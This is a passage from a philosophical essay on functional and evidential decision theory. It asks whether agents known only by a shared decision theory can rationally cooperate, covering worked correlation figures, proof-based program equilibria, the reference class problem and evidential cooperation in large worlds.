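With an accuracy r of 0.9, p is 0.82, q is 0.18 and the influence c is 0.64. With r = 0.6, c is only 0.04. Cooperation is worthwhile in the donation game if r is above about 0.68, and in the twins' dilemma if r is above 0.52. If the agents differ in accuracy, c is (2r₁ − 1)(2r₂ − 1), so an agent with accuracy 0.9 has an influence of 0.16 over one with accuracy 0.6, which is just enough for the donation game. Under the causal-style version, an agent's influence is zero in all these cases, unless she thinks that both agents might be using the same approximation.

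These figures depend on the agents' uncertainty about the ideal answer. If they give probability s to its being C, then

c = (2r − 1)²s(1 − s) / [(2r − 1)²s(1 − s) + r(1 − r)].

This falls as they become more certain:

| Accuracy (r) | 50% sure of C | 90% sure | 99% sure | Certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0 |

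Once an agent is certain of the ideal answer, she learns from her own output only whether she has made an error. Her errors are unrelated to the other agent's, so her output is no evidence of what the other agent will choose. Suppose a player in the donation game is certain that the ideal answer is C, and thinks each of the other 19 players has a 90% chance of matching it. She expects $34.20 if she sends C and $39.20 if she sends D. People who have read that FDT cooperates with twins, and believe it, are close to this position.

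Kollin recognises that the conditional version secures cooperation only if nothing screens off the correlation. The version Kollin defends is also updateless, so the agent uses the probabilities she had before working out the answer. Unlike an ordinary follower of EDT, she could then still act on an influence of 0.64 after discovering what the ideal theory recommends.

The ideal answer depends partly on how strongly the agents' choices are correlated, which in turn depends on how unsure they are about that answer, but the model treats it as a fixed fact that they try to discover. The model may also be too strict in assuming that their errors are independent. If both use the same method with probability w, then c at even odds is w + (1 − w)(2r − 1)², and it remains at w even after they learn the ideal answer.

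A high c doesn't guarantee cooperation either. Kollin points out that agents with little intelligence or computing power might be strongly correlated but fail to take the correlation into account, and so may all defect.

### Can the agents recover a shared node?

Kollin considers several ways the causal-style version might still secure cooperation. The agents might follow the ideal theory exactly in easy cases, which could include the standard prisoner's dilemma, and approximate it only in hard ones. They would then share a node for the easy cases. But Kollin treats a node as a table that lists an action for every situation it covers. If the agents disagree about whether even one situation is easy, their tables differ, and so do their nodes. Giving each situation its own node could avoid this, but where situations vary gradually, there may be no obvious way to separate them.

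Kollin may be asking for more agreement than FDT requires. In Yudkowsky and Soares's notation, a node stands for the output of FDT on one set of inputs, so two agents could disagree about every other problem and still share the node for this one. But the inputs include each agent's whole model of the world, and two strangers who receive the donation-game letter have different models. They could share a node only if they first reduced the problem to the same simple form, leaving out everything that distinguishes them.

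Agents might also converge on an obvious way of approximating the theory, just as two people who have to meet without a plan might both go to the main railway station. Kollin agrees that this could happen and would strengthen the correlation, but doubts that agents would converge on exactly the same method, because an agent with more computing power would have to give up some accuracy to match one with less. Approximate convergence would still help the conditional version, but the causal-style version needs the methods to be identical.

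Finnveden suggested that agents could use their knowledge that their approximations depend on the ideal theory. Each would reason as though she were setting the ideal theory's output, which would give her partial influence over the other. Kollin thinks this fails when both agents do it. Alice imagines that she is the ideal agent and that Bob is approximating the theory. She expects Bob to imagine a game between two ideal agents, and therefore to cooperate, so she decides she can safely defect. Bob reasons the same way about Alice, and both defect. Kollin admits that this kind of reasoning still needs a formal treatment.

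These arguments assume that agents begin with the ideal theory and simplify it. Two AI developers might instead each give a system a few basic principles, which the system then refines as it becomes more capable. Kollin expects that the correlation could be lower then, because the principles or how they develop might differ. This could prevent cooperation even under the conditional version, but it wouldn't make cooperation more likely under the causal-style version, because the systems would be no more likely to share a node.

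A commenter on Kollin's post objects that the post takes the rules for logical nodes too seriously. Agents include such nodes in a model because they help predict what happens when someone makes a decision, and agents with different interests may draw them differently. On this view, an agent could reasonably use one node for two slightly different approximations. But she would first have to judge how often their outputs agree, so she would still have to estimate the correlation.

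### Supposing that FDT gives a different answer

Even two perfect followers of FDT must be able to suppose that it recommends something other than what it does. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, doubts that this makes sense. If FDT recommends cooperating to the twins, then "FDT recommends defecting" is mathematically false, yet an agent who considers defecting has to suppose that it is true. Anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so her supposition implies both that her twin defects and that her twin cooperates.

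Yudkowsky and Soares regard this difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians have no trouble reasoning about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though the conjecture or its denial is probably a contradiction. An FDT agent also has to answer only a narrow kind of question, such as how a twin's act would change if the algorithm's output did. Schwarz replies that nobody has a good model of how to suppose impossible things, and that probabilities revised in this way would break the ordinary rules of probability.

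Another of Schwarz's questions may be more pressing for someone who knows a counterpart only by its class. When an agent supposes that FDT gives a different answer to her problem, should she also suppose that it gives a different answer to similar problems? For example, a counterpart's letter might offer $6 for defecting instead of $5. If the agent holds FDT's answer to that letter fixed, her choice has no bearing on the counterpart's. If she lets it vary, she needs a rule for how far the change extends, and any measure of similarity between algorithms would have to supply that rule. Schwarz warns that without such a limit, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem.

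His example Procreation shows how treating "uses FDT" as a strong link can leave an agent worse off. A man is deciding whether to have children. He is sure that they would make his life miserable, but he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable life to none, so under FDT he should have children. A man who follows CDT would remain childless and have a much better life.

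The commenter artifax replied that the story is inconsistent if father and son are certain to choose alike. Each father must have had a father who made the same choice, but the first would have had no such reason to accept a miserable life. Schwarz answered that he had intended the link to be less than certain, which avoids the contradiction. Kollin's argument offers another solution, because a real father and son would approximate FDT differently. They would therefore have separate nodes, and under the causal-style version the son could remain childless. But having separate nodes also prevents two strangers in the donation game from cooperating.

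### Identical code and provable behaviour

Computer scientists and game theorists have studied a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the difference between a name and a behavioural property is exact. Each player submits a program, which receives the other program's source code before it outputs C (cooperate) or D (defect). In the 1980s, J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee independently proposed a program that outputs C if the other program's code is identical to its own, and D otherwise. If both players submit this program, both programs cooperate, and neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

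LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014), in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner’s Dilemma via Löb’s Theorem*, call this kind of program CliqueBot. Two CliqueBots defect against each other if they use different schemes for encoding programs as numbers. Howard's version, written in BASIC, and McAfee's, written as a formula in recursion theory, wouldn't cooperate either. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, notes that even if a player only adds a comment to the code, which doesn't change how the program runs, the original defects against it. Two agents may therefore both be CliqueBots and still defect against each other, and Kollin argues much the same about agents that use FDT.

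LaVictoire and colleagues study an alternative called FairBot, which outputs C if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and D otherwise. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Two FairBots' choices are not obvious, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does. The answer follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If Peano arithmetic can prove the statement "if X is provable, then X is true", then it can prove X.

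Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates and B the statement that the second does, and let □ mean "there is a proof that". The argument then runs as follows:

1. From the way the programs work, □A implies B, and □B implies A.
2. A proof of "A and B" would provide a proof of A and a proof of B.
3. So □(A and B) implies "A and B".
4. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" is provable. Both programs find a proof and cooperate.

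The argument does not require the programs to be copies. FairBots written in different programming languages cooperate, and FairBots that search for proofs in different formal systems can too. If Peano arithmetic is sound, no program can exploit FairBot by defecting while FairBot cooperates. But FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though its owner would do better if FairBot defected. LaVictoire and colleagues therefore propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program defects against a program that always defects.

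Programs built on quite different principles can all cooperate with one another. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, considers FairBot, PrudentBot and two other programs. One cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's. The other cooperates with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result. Oesterheld proves that any two of the four cooperate with each other if PrudentBot's standard of proof allows for ε. With ε at 0.1, the copying program defects against an unconditional defector only 90% of the time, so a PrudentBot that requires 95% will defect against it. CliqueBot does not cooperate with any of the four.

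These programs achieve cooperation by reading each other's code, which the recipients of the donation-game letter can't do. The program a player submits also causally affects what the other program outputs, so even a follower of CDT could have reason to submit FairBot. If FairBot received only the one-sentence description in the letter, it would find no proof and output D.

But the proof relies only on the fact that each program cooperates if it can prove that the other does. In principle, a class description could replace the code if it guaranteed this fact and both agents could use it as a premise in their proofs, but the description "uses FDT" doesn't guarantee this fact.

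### What a description would have to contain

Some descriptions have nothing to do with how an agent decides. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), MacAskill imagines a predictor in Newcomb's problem who knows only whether people are Scottish or English, and that Scots tend to take one box and the English two. The predictor isn't running the agent's algorithm or anything like it. MacAskill argues that FDT would treat this link as a mere statistical correlation and recommend taking both boxes, even though its support for taking one box was supposed to be a main attraction. The decision theorist Abram Demski suggested that supporters of FDT could accept this result. A shared nationality, like the relatives' inherited impulse to give, would then be no reason to cooperate.

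The description "uses FDT" covers part of how an agent decides, but it leaves out most of what determines its choice. For one agent's choice to settle another's, the description would have to specify a function that both compute and every input that affects its output, including beliefs, preferences and how each agent represents the problem. It would also have to rule out mistakes in the computation.

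It wouldn't have to specify the method of calculation. In *i want to review fdt are my criticisms legitimate*, DragonGod criticises FDT for relying on sameness of algorithm, pointing out that quicksort, merge sort and bubble sort are different algorithms that compute the same function. However, Yudkowsky and Soares define dependence in terms of computing the same function, and allow that their two calculators may differ in design. Two agents who approximate FDT by different methods could therefore still be logically dependent in the donation game, if both methods were certain to give the same answer. Kollin's argument is a reason for strangers not to assume this, but doesn't rule it out.

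The description must also leave open which answer the function gives. If a player knows that her counterpart always cooperates, she knows what it will choose but has no influence over that choice. If she knows only that it always answers as she does, she knows nothing in advance about what it will choose, but her influence over the choice is 1.

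## Which class is the right one, and is there a fact about how correlated two agents are?

A counterpart who uses FDT also belongs to a culture and holds certain values. Suppose that in past donation games 80% of FDT users cooperated, but only 30% of people from his culture and 55% of people with his values did. A player predicting whether he will cooperate then has three different probabilities and no obvious reason to prefer one.

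Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) describes it as the problem that an event's probability can change depending on how we classify the event. Philosophers usually raise it against defining probability as frequency, but Hájek argues that it also affects versions of the other main interpretations, including the one that treats probabilities as degrees of belief. He thinks accepting that a probability is always relative to some condition solves part of the problem. "80%, given that he uses FDT" and "30%, given his culture" can then both be true. But he concedes that this doesn't tell anyone which probability to act on.

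A player who wants to know her influence over her counterpart has to classify herself as well as him. If she thinks of them both as FDT users, her own choice looks like a sample from his class and so like evidence about what he will choose, but it looks like no evidence if she thinks of them as members of two cultures that seldom agree.

### Using everything one knows

The usual Bayesian reply is that she should condition on everything she knows about the counterpart and herself instead of picking a class. If she knows that he has all three features, she needs the probability for someone with all three, and the separate records are only partial evidence about that. If she knows only that he uses FDT, her probability is an average over the cultures and values he might have, weighted by how likely she thinks each is for an FDT user. "Uses FDT" is then a summary of her information, and she hasn't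 chosen it over some rival class.

This tells her which information to use, but not what number to reach. Each detail she adds makes the class smaller, until the counterpart is its only member and she has no record of how he plays. She then has to extrapolate from agents who share some of his features, so she must judge which features matter. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) makes a similar objection to the idea that reading probabilities as credences, or degrees of belief, avoids the problem. It argues that the main difficulty is working out which objective considerations should constrain those credences.

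*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can efficiently reduce the reference class problem for someone who predicts many cases at once, though they can't solve it for a single individual. An insurer can compare thousands of forecasts with what happened to the policyholders. The recipient of a donation-game letter has no outcomes to check her prediction against before she replies, and an agent who hopes to cooperate with distant civilisations will never have any.

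### Dividing a correlation into shares

Statisticians use variance-components models to divide the variation in a trait among its sources. Such a model, here with invented numbers, shows how a class description can summarise what a player knows. Suppose that cooperation scores 1, defection scores 0, and agents in general cooperate half the time. The variance of a choice is then 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. An agent's decision theory accounts for 10% of that variance, her culture for 30%, her values for 20%, and everything peculiar to her for the remaining 40%. The four components are uncorrelated, and agents who differ in a feature have uncorrelated components for it.

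Two agents' choices then vary together only through the components they share. If both use FDT and have nothing else in common, their covariance is 0.10 × 0.25, and dividing by the variance of 0.25 gives a correlation of 0.10. If they also share a culture, the correlation is 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40. If they share values too, it is 0.60.

For choices between two options, this correlation equals c as long as both agents have the same base rate, meaning the same overall probability m of cooperating. The counterpart cooperates with probability p if the player does and q if she doesn't, so m = mp + (1 − m)q. The covariance is the probability that both cooperate, minus the product of their base rates:

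mp − m² = m(p − m) = m(1 − m)(p − q).

Each choice has variance m(1 − m). Dividing by this leaves p − q, which is c.

The table's last column gives the player's expected gain from cooperating instead of defecting in the donation game if she shares only the listed features with all 19 other players.

| Shared features | c | p | q | Gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.45 | −$1.20 |
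| Decision theory and culture | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 | $10.20 |
| Decision theory, culture and values | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 | $17.80 |

With these numbers, a player who is sure that the others share only her decision theory should defect. But knowing that they use FDT doesn't rule out other similarities. If she thinks each has a 25% chance of also coming from her culture, her influence is 0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.175, which is enough to justify cooperating.

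When two agents cooperate at different base rates, the correlation between them can differ from the influence each has over the other. Suppose the player cooperates half the time, the counterpart a fifth of the time, and the correlation is 0.40. Her influence over him is then 0.32, while his over her is 0.50. Oesterheld assumes throughout his paper that the dependence between agents is linear, so that the Pearson correlation coefficient can measure it. That assumption is harmless for two-option choices, since two such choices with zero correlation are independent, but a player still has to convert the coefficient into influence before comparing it with her threshold.

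The shares also depend on how we describe the agents. If culture influences which decision theory people adopt, some of the variation could be attributed to either feature, and it is assigned to whichever is listed first. A finer description, such as whether an agent has read Hofstadter, might move variance from the individual share to a shared one. So we still face the reference class problem when we choose which components to include.

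The shares also don't determine the player's influence once she has watched others play. If she already knows how often FDT users cooperate, her influence over a counterpart who has only the theory in common with her falls from 0.10 to zero, even though FDT users differ from everyone else as much as before.

### Is there anything to be right about?

Two players could agree on this model and disagree about the shares. Enough evidence would settle a disagreement about how heritable height is, but some people who study cooperation between agents that have no contact with each other argue that it might not settle this one. Their reason is that the correlation between two agents' reasoning depends partly on how the person estimating it happens to think.

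Suppose Alice and Bob face a prisoner's dilemma and can read each other's source code, but each program is too complex for the other to predict. If Alice notices that the programs have much the same structure, or that the same training process produced them, she becomes more confident that they will give the same output. The correlation consists of her giving high probability to "both cooperate" and "both defect", and low probability to the two mixed outcomes.

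Each program's output is a mathematical fact, and Alice may eventually learn it. But c compares two suppositions, and only one of them will turn out to be true. If she cooperates, she can check whether Bob cooperated too, but not what he would have done if she had defected, because it was mathematically impossible for her program to output anything but C on that input. Asking what he would have done is like asking whether Fermat's Last Theorem would hold if the second digit of π were 9. Schwarz raised a similar difficulty for FDT, but here it also affects followers of EDT, who condition on their own possible outputs.

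Logical induction makes the worry more precise. It is a formal theory of how a reasoner with limited computing power can assign probabilities to mathematical statements. A logical inductor works like a betting market in which many simple rules, called traders, bet on statements, and those that bet well gain influence over the probabilities. A bet on what Bob will do if Alice cooperates is settled only if she cooperates. If she never does, traders that bet wrongly on that case lose nothing. Two inductors with different initial traders can therefore converge on the same probabilities for provable facts but still assign different probabilities to such conditionals.

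This could make both agents miss a deal they wanted. Suppose Alice considers binding herself to cooperate with anyone who makes the same commitment. Using her rules of thumb, she predicts that Bob would respond badly, so she doesn't. Bob, using different rules, has concluded that he would have reciprocated. Neither prediction is tested, so neither agent learns anything, and they could fail the same way again.

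Being rational doesn't fix the correlation either, according to a result in Treutlein (2023), *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*. The result uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's concept of a dependency equilibrium, which is a joint belief about what all the players will do, under which every act a player might take has the best expected payoff given that she takes it. Suppose Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to give the other $3. Cooperating is best for each if both are sure that they will choose alike, and defecting is best if both think that their choices are independent. Either belief is consistent with both of them being rational. Treutlein proves more generally that any outcome that leaves somebody better off than an ordinary equilibrium, and nobody worse off, is a dependency equilibrium. The theorem shows that cooperation can be rational given suitable beliefs, but not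 that Alice has any reason to hold those beliefs about Bob.

Oesterheld is more optimistic that there is a right answer. He doubts that any simple principle describes how decisions in different situations correlate, but thinks the correlations would follow from a solution to two larger problems, decision theory and naturalised induction. Naturalised induction is the problem of how an agent should form beliefs about a world that contains the agent itself. He compares the task to finding the maxim behind an act, as Kant's categorical imperative requires. Nobody knows exactly how to do either, but he thinks it makes sense to speak of a correct answer about correlations, even though there may be no single correct maxim.

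He also says that the solution probably depends on priors, which leaves much of the dispute open. In the Beta model, c is 0.33 for a player with a uniform prior and 0.01 for one with a Beta(50, 50) prior, so only the first should cooperate in the donation game. If both then watch 1,000 members of the class play, both values fall to about 0.001, so the evidence that brings the players closer to agreement also removes nearly all of the correlation. A theory of induction would have to determine which prior was right before the evidence came in, and many Bayesians doubt that anything could. An agent who isn't sure whether these Bayesians are right can't easily weigh the two positions, since she would need a prior to do it.

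The sceptical argument doesn't rule out agreement in practice. A few rules of thumb may be so useful for predicting mathematics that every capable reasoner acquires them, and "a near copy of me will probably do what I do" seems a good candidate. We can be less confident about agents who share only a decision theory, because the number of ways two programs might interact grows very fast as they become more complex, and a reasoner may have fewer observations of each kind of interaction.

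### How two reasoners might settle a disagreement

Suppose two people, A and B, must jointly decide whether to sacrifice $1 in the hope that a distant agent will make a similar sacrifice, worth $3 to them. A thinks the distant agent will do so with probability 0.9 if they make the sacrifice and 0.3 if they don't. B thinks the probabilities are 0.35 and 0.3. A therefore estimates c, the difference between the two probabilities, at 0.6, and B estimates it at 0.05. The sacrifice is worthwhile only if c is above one third.

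They could look for another action whose value they agree on, but that only avoids the question. They could average their estimates, which gives 0.325 and narrowly rules out the sacrifice, but an average ignores their reasons for those estimates. Babic, Gaba and colleagues (2025), in *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians*, object to pooling credences alone because many different bodies of evidence can lead a group to the same credence. Suppose A and B both start from a uniform prior and each sees five members of a class play. Each then has a c of 1/8, and so does their average. That is correct if they saw the same five members, but if they saw different ones, they have ten observations between them and c should be 1/13.

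More ambitiously, A and B could compare the rules of thumb behind their estimates. They can't check their views about the distant agent, but they can apply the same rules to thousands of other mathematical questions whose answers they can check, and give more weight to the rules that do better. In logical induction, this would mean combining the bets of the most successful traders from each of their markets. They could also put all the traders into a single market from the start and give it everything A or B has observed. This takes much more computation, but it would expose a trader that had looked good only because its rivals were poor.

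Both methods assume that a rule that succeeds on questions we can check will also succeed on questions we can't. We make a similar assumption whenever we apply past experience to a new case, but the gap here is unusually wide, because no amount of success shows that a rule is right about a supposition that never comes true. We may also learn too much, because the observations that make a rule good enough to judge the distant agent may also reveal what that agent does, in which case c is zero.

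These remedies require A and B to talk to each other. Alice and Bob, who disagree about how correlated they are, have a harder problem even if they can communicate. If Alice's program prints "If you say 'coconut', I will cooperate", Bob learns for certain only that it prints this sentence. He still needs his own rules of thumb to judge what it would do if he said "coconut". They could both adopt a proof-based program such as FairBot, but each would first have to predict how the other would respond. Alice could also occasionally cooperate at random to find out what happens, but that works only if she meets Bob repeatedly and sees the results. It could also end a good arrangement as easily as start one, and a random choice is poor evidence of how she reasons.

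A more basic objection is that agents shouldn't treat their correlation as something given that they have to estimate. On this view, two programs seldom control each other, but both can decide to follow a third computation, a kind of contract, before either knows what that computation will output. Because both follow the same computation, they don't need to agree about how similar they are in other respects. The computation needn't fully describe either agent, and each can understand it perfectly without understanding the other.

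This is a good answer for agents who can identify a suitable contract and tell that the other is following it. A player who knows her counterpart only as "someone who thinks about odd problems as I do" can't do this. She would have to estimate the chance that he had settled on the same contract, and in the donation game it would need to be above 13%, if their choices were otherwise unrelated. She would still be guessing how alike they are, although it may be easier to guess which contract someone like her would pick than to judge how similar their minds are.

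### Attempts at a measure

If a formula could calculate the correlation from two agents' programs, they would have less to disagree about. One proposal compares the programs' outputs and the steps by which they reached them. It treats each program as a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, and keeps a record, or trace, of the tape after every step. The score is

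d(outputs) + 1 − exp(−S),

where d counts how far two strings of symbols differ. S adds up the differences between the two traces, working backwards from the end and multiplying the difference k steps before the output by γᵏ, where γ is a discount factor. Lower scores mean greater similarity, and two identical programs score 0.

With γ at 0.5, two programs that give the same output score 0.39 if they differ by a single bit just before it, and 0.03 if they differ by a single bit five steps before it. If their outputs differ by a bit, the score is at least 1, however similar their earlier steps were. The score includes the traces to distinguish programs that agree for similar reasons from those that agree by accident, whose outputs might diverge if the input changed slightly.

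But the formula uses only one run of each program, so it doesn't test what happens when the input changes. It also needs both outputs, and a player who already has her counterpart's output has no influence left to measure. Even for an outside observer, the score doesn't estimate c. For the two agents who approximate FDT with 90% accuracy, c was 0.64 whether or not their outputs matched, but the formula would score them below 1 if the outputs matched and at 1 or more if they didn't.

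Comparing traces step by step also penalises differences that don't matter. A program that writes from right to left looks quite unlike one that does the same calculation from left to right. A revised version of the formula is meant to correct this with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing the credit for a joint result among its contributors. It calculates how much each cell of the tape contributes to one bit of the output at each step, then rearranges one tape to match the other as closely as possible. But it still gives a large distance between two programs that do the same two halves of a calculation in opposite orders. Neither version can represent a negative correlation, because a distance between programs can't show that one tends to do the opposite of the other.

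*Speculations on information under logical uncertainty* (TsviBT, 2016) proposes a way to measure how informative calculation X is about calculation Y without comparing programs directly. It uses a predictor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to the results of calculations it hasn't carried out. We record the predictor's probabilities for Y, give it the result of X, and see how far those probabilities move. If the predictor assigns a 50% chance to a counterpart cooperating, and 82% when given the fact that the player cooperates, then the player's choice is informative about the counterpart's, whatever their traces look like.

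This notion of information differs from the ordinary one. Suppose X and Y are two unrelated calculations, each equally likely to output 0 or 1, and Z is 1 when exactly one of them outputs 1. In ordinary information theory, learning Y alone reveals nothing about Z. But a predictor with limited time that already knows Y can devote all its time to X, and might become 80% sure of the right answer for Z. TsviBT counts this as an advantage, since knowing Y does help to predict Z. But it complicates a player's estimate of her influence, because one calculation can help predict another by saving work, without making their outputs tend to match.

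To get c from such a predictor, we would tell it first that the player cooperates and then that she defects, and take the difference between the two probabilities it gives. One of those statements is false, and TsviBT points out that a predictor given a false result for one calculation might not carry it through to related ones. It might instead conclude that the first calculation is behaving strangely and has nothing to do with the others. The estimate of c would then be too low even for close copies.

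The answer also depends on the choice of predictor. A predictor powerful enough to compute Y by itself gains nothing from X, so it would show no dependence even between a program and its exact duplicate. A weak predictor might miss a real dependence. Allowing more time doesn't solve this, because a predictor needs time to use its information, but given enough time it will compute Y. TsviBT sees some hope that differences between good predictors would stop mattering in large cases, but doesn't think the proposal works as it stands. Two players who disagreed about their correlation could use the proposal to make their disagreement exact, but they would first have to agree on a predictor.

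## Does widening the class dilute the correlation until it no longer matters?

A loose description such as "uses a functional decision theory" may fit a vast number of agents, most of whom differ from the player in many ways. As a reference class gets wider, her average influence over its members usually falls, which we can call dilution. Dilution by itself doesn't rule out cooperating with anyone known only by such a description, because her reason to cooperate also depends on how many members the class has.

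If a class has N other members and her average influence over them is c, her total influence is N × c. This is how many more cooperators she should expect if she cooperates instead of defecting, and in the donation game it has to exceed 2.5. Widening the class lowers the total only if the average falls by a larger factor than the membership grows. If the membership doubles, for example, the average has to fall by more than half.

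Suppose a player has an influence of 0.40 over each of 100 agents who think about odd decision problems almost exactly as she does, 0.01 over each of another 10,000 who share only her decision theory, and none over a further million who are merely intelligent.

| Class | Members | Average influence | Total influence | Total if only 19 random members play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think almost exactly alike | 100 | 0.40 | 40 | 7.6 |
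| Use the same decision theory | 10,100 | 0.014 | 140 | 0.26 |
| Are intelligent | 1,010,100 | 0.00014 | 140 | 0.003 |

Her average influence falls by a factor of nearly 3,000 from the first row to the last, while her total influence rises from 40 to 140. Each wider class still contains the members of the narrower one, and counting more agents doesn't reduce her influence over those members. The total can therefore fall only if her net influence over the added agents is negative.

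The last column shows a different way of widening a class. The organiser always recruits 19 players, and only their description becomes vaguer. The player should cooperate if the recruits come from the first class and defect if they come from either of the others. Dilution is therefore a serious problem for someone who receives the donation-game letter. It may not be a problem in ECL, where the counterparts are all the agents who fit the description.

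### Ten million more cooperators

Oesterheld grants that 99.99% of agents in the universe may not correlate with us, since many of them probably don't know about superrationality. Suppose our cooperation makes each of the rest 1% more likely to cooperate. If there are a billion of them, we can expect 10 million more cooperators. The whole population is then 10 trillion, and our average influence over it is one in a million.

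He offers the 1% as an example, not an estimate. A much smaller influence would also suffice if there were enough agents, but an influence of zero would not, however many there were.

This argument multiplies a small probability by a large number, which may remind readers of Pascal's mugging. In that thought experiment, a stranger promises you an astronomical reward for your wallet. You think he is almost certainly lying, but if the promised reward is large enough, handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Oesterheld replies that the victim will almost certainly get nothing, whereas a cooperator will very probably get a good result, because there are so many separate chances of one. He compares this to a box of a million balls. If each ball has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being blue, independently of the others, you can be confident that the box holds quite a few blue balls.

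The comparison fits the billion agents if each independently has a 1% chance of sharing the player's reasoning and otherwise chooses independently of her. The number who share it is then almost certain to be within 10,000 of 10 million. Suppose instead there is a 1% chance that all billion share her reasoning and a 99% chance that none of them does. Her influence over each is still 0.01, and she still expects 10 million more cooperators on average, but her choice is probably linked to nobody's. Oesterheld's reply no longer works in this case because, as he says, it requires the agents' decisions to be mostly independent of one another.

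Some doubts about correlation apply to all counterparts at once. If Kollin is right that the causal-style version of FDT gives an agent no influence over anyone who approximates the theory differently, then it gives her none over a billion such agents. A 1% chance of being linked to everyone is still far higher than the probabilities in Pascal's mugging, but the smaller that chance gets, the more similar the two cases become.

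In the Beta model, the members' choices are partly correlated. A player with a Beta(49.5, 49.5) prior has an influence of 0.01 over each member. If there are a billion members, her cooperation raises the expected number of cooperators by 10 million, though she remains unsure of the actual number by about 50 million either way. It also raises the probability of majority cooperation from 46% to 54%.

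*The Evidentialist's Wager* (2021) addresses another shared doubt, whether EDT is the right theory at all. It argues that the existence of correlated agents raises the stakes for an altruist if EDT is true but doesn't change the stakes if CDT is true. With enough such agents, an altruist who thinks CDT is considerably more likely should still act as EDT recommends. The argument assumes that her confidence in the two theories isn't too unequal, so it doesn't apply if she thinks EDT has only a minute chance of being right.

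Wilkinson (2022) argues in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?* that large numbers also affect how an agent should treat risk. Suppose she can either save one person from drowning for certain or take a gamble with a 1 in 37 chance of saving 38. If she dislikes risk, she may prefer the certain rescue. But under EDT, her choice is evidence about what many similar agents choose in similar situations. If a million of them gamble, they will almost certainly save more people than if they all choose the certain rescue, and the expected difference is about 27,000 people.

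Wilkinson acknowledges that the gambles may not succeed or fail independently, because one that works here may also be a good strategy elsewhere. The argument still holds if this dependence weakens with distance, which Wilkinson finds plausible. However, the dependence wouldn't weaken if success were based on something that is the same everywhere, such as a fact of logic.

### When helpers must choose whom to help

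More cooperators are useful to the player only if their help reaches something she values. Oesterheld illustrates this with n agents whose decisions are perfectly correlated and who have unrelated goals. Each can either produce a benefit of b_u for their own values, or produce a benefit of b_other for each of k agents picked at random from the group. If the player takes the first option, so does everyone else, and her values gain b_u. If she takes the second, so does everyone else, and each of the n agents has a k/n chance of picking her. Her expected gain is then

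n × (k/n) × b_other = k × b_other.

She should therefore help the others if k × b_other > b_u. The size of the group cancels out, because a larger group has more helpers but each one is less likely to pick her. If k is 1, she should help a stranger whenever the stranger would gain more than she gives up, so her own values have no priority over anyone else's. Oesterheld admits that such perfect symmetry is unrealistic.

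In his example, only correlated agents receive help. As an illustration of what happens otherwise, suppose the helpers can't tell who is correlated with them, and pick recipients at random from a wider class of M agents. If a share q of the class is correlated with the player, there are qM helpers, each with a k/M chance of picking her. Her expected gain becomes

qM × (k/M) × b_other = q × k × b_other.

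If the correlation is imperfect, we also multiply by c, her influence over each correlated agent. The product q × c is her average influence over the whole class, so in this case dilution reduces her gain proportionally.

With Oesterheld's billion agents, q is 0.0001 and c is 0.01. If each cooperator helps one random agent out of the 10 trillion, the help must be worth more than a million times what the helper gives up. The player expects 10 million more cooperators, each with a 1 in 10 trillion chance of picking her. If the cooperators could restrict their help to the billion correlated agents, the threshold would fall to 100 times. The agent who could add either 1 unit to what she values or 100 units to what others value would then just break even.

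In the donation game, each cooperator helps all the other players, so nobody has to pick recipients. If a million uncorrelated players joined, they would also benefit from a player's cooperation, at no extra cost to her. She would still gain $2 from each additional cooperator. Oesterheld says it doesn't matter if we inadvertently help many "free riders", and he is right about help of this kind.

Help between distant civilisations has features of both cases. An agent who creates art benefits everyone in the universe who values art being created there, however many they are, but she can't use the same resources to reduce suffering. She therefore has to divide her help among values, though not among the agents who hold them. Uncorrelated agents reduce the player's gain only if their mix of values differs from that of the correlated agents and the helpers can't tell which values the correlated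 agents hold.

Treutlein's model of ECL includes both the number of agents and their similarity. An agent's expected utility is the sum of what she does for her own values and (n − 1) times what another agent can be expected to do for them. To calculate the second part, she weights each type's contribution by the probability that another agent is of that type. When n is large, the first part is negligible. Treutlein argues that these probabilities can account for any doubt about whether the others are similar enough, much as q does above. A large n doesn't guarantee that cooperation is worthwhile, because if many agents share her values, they give something up too, so the losses also grow with the number of agents and that number cancels out.

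### Agents who do the opposite

Some newcomers to a wider class might tend to do the opposite of what the player does. Oesterheld's lower bound on the average covariance between n agents, −1/(4(n − 1)), limits how strong this tendency can be overall. The bound follows from the fact that a variance can't be negative:

1. Score cooperation as 1 and defection as 0, and let S be the number of agents who cooperate.
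2. The variance of S is the sum of the n individual variances, plus the covariances of all n(n − 1) ordered pairs of different agents.
3. Each individual variance is at most 1/4, so together they are at most n/4.
4. Since the variance of S is at least zero, the covariances must add up to at least −n/4.
5. Dividing by n(n − 1) gives an average of at least −1/(4(n − 1)).

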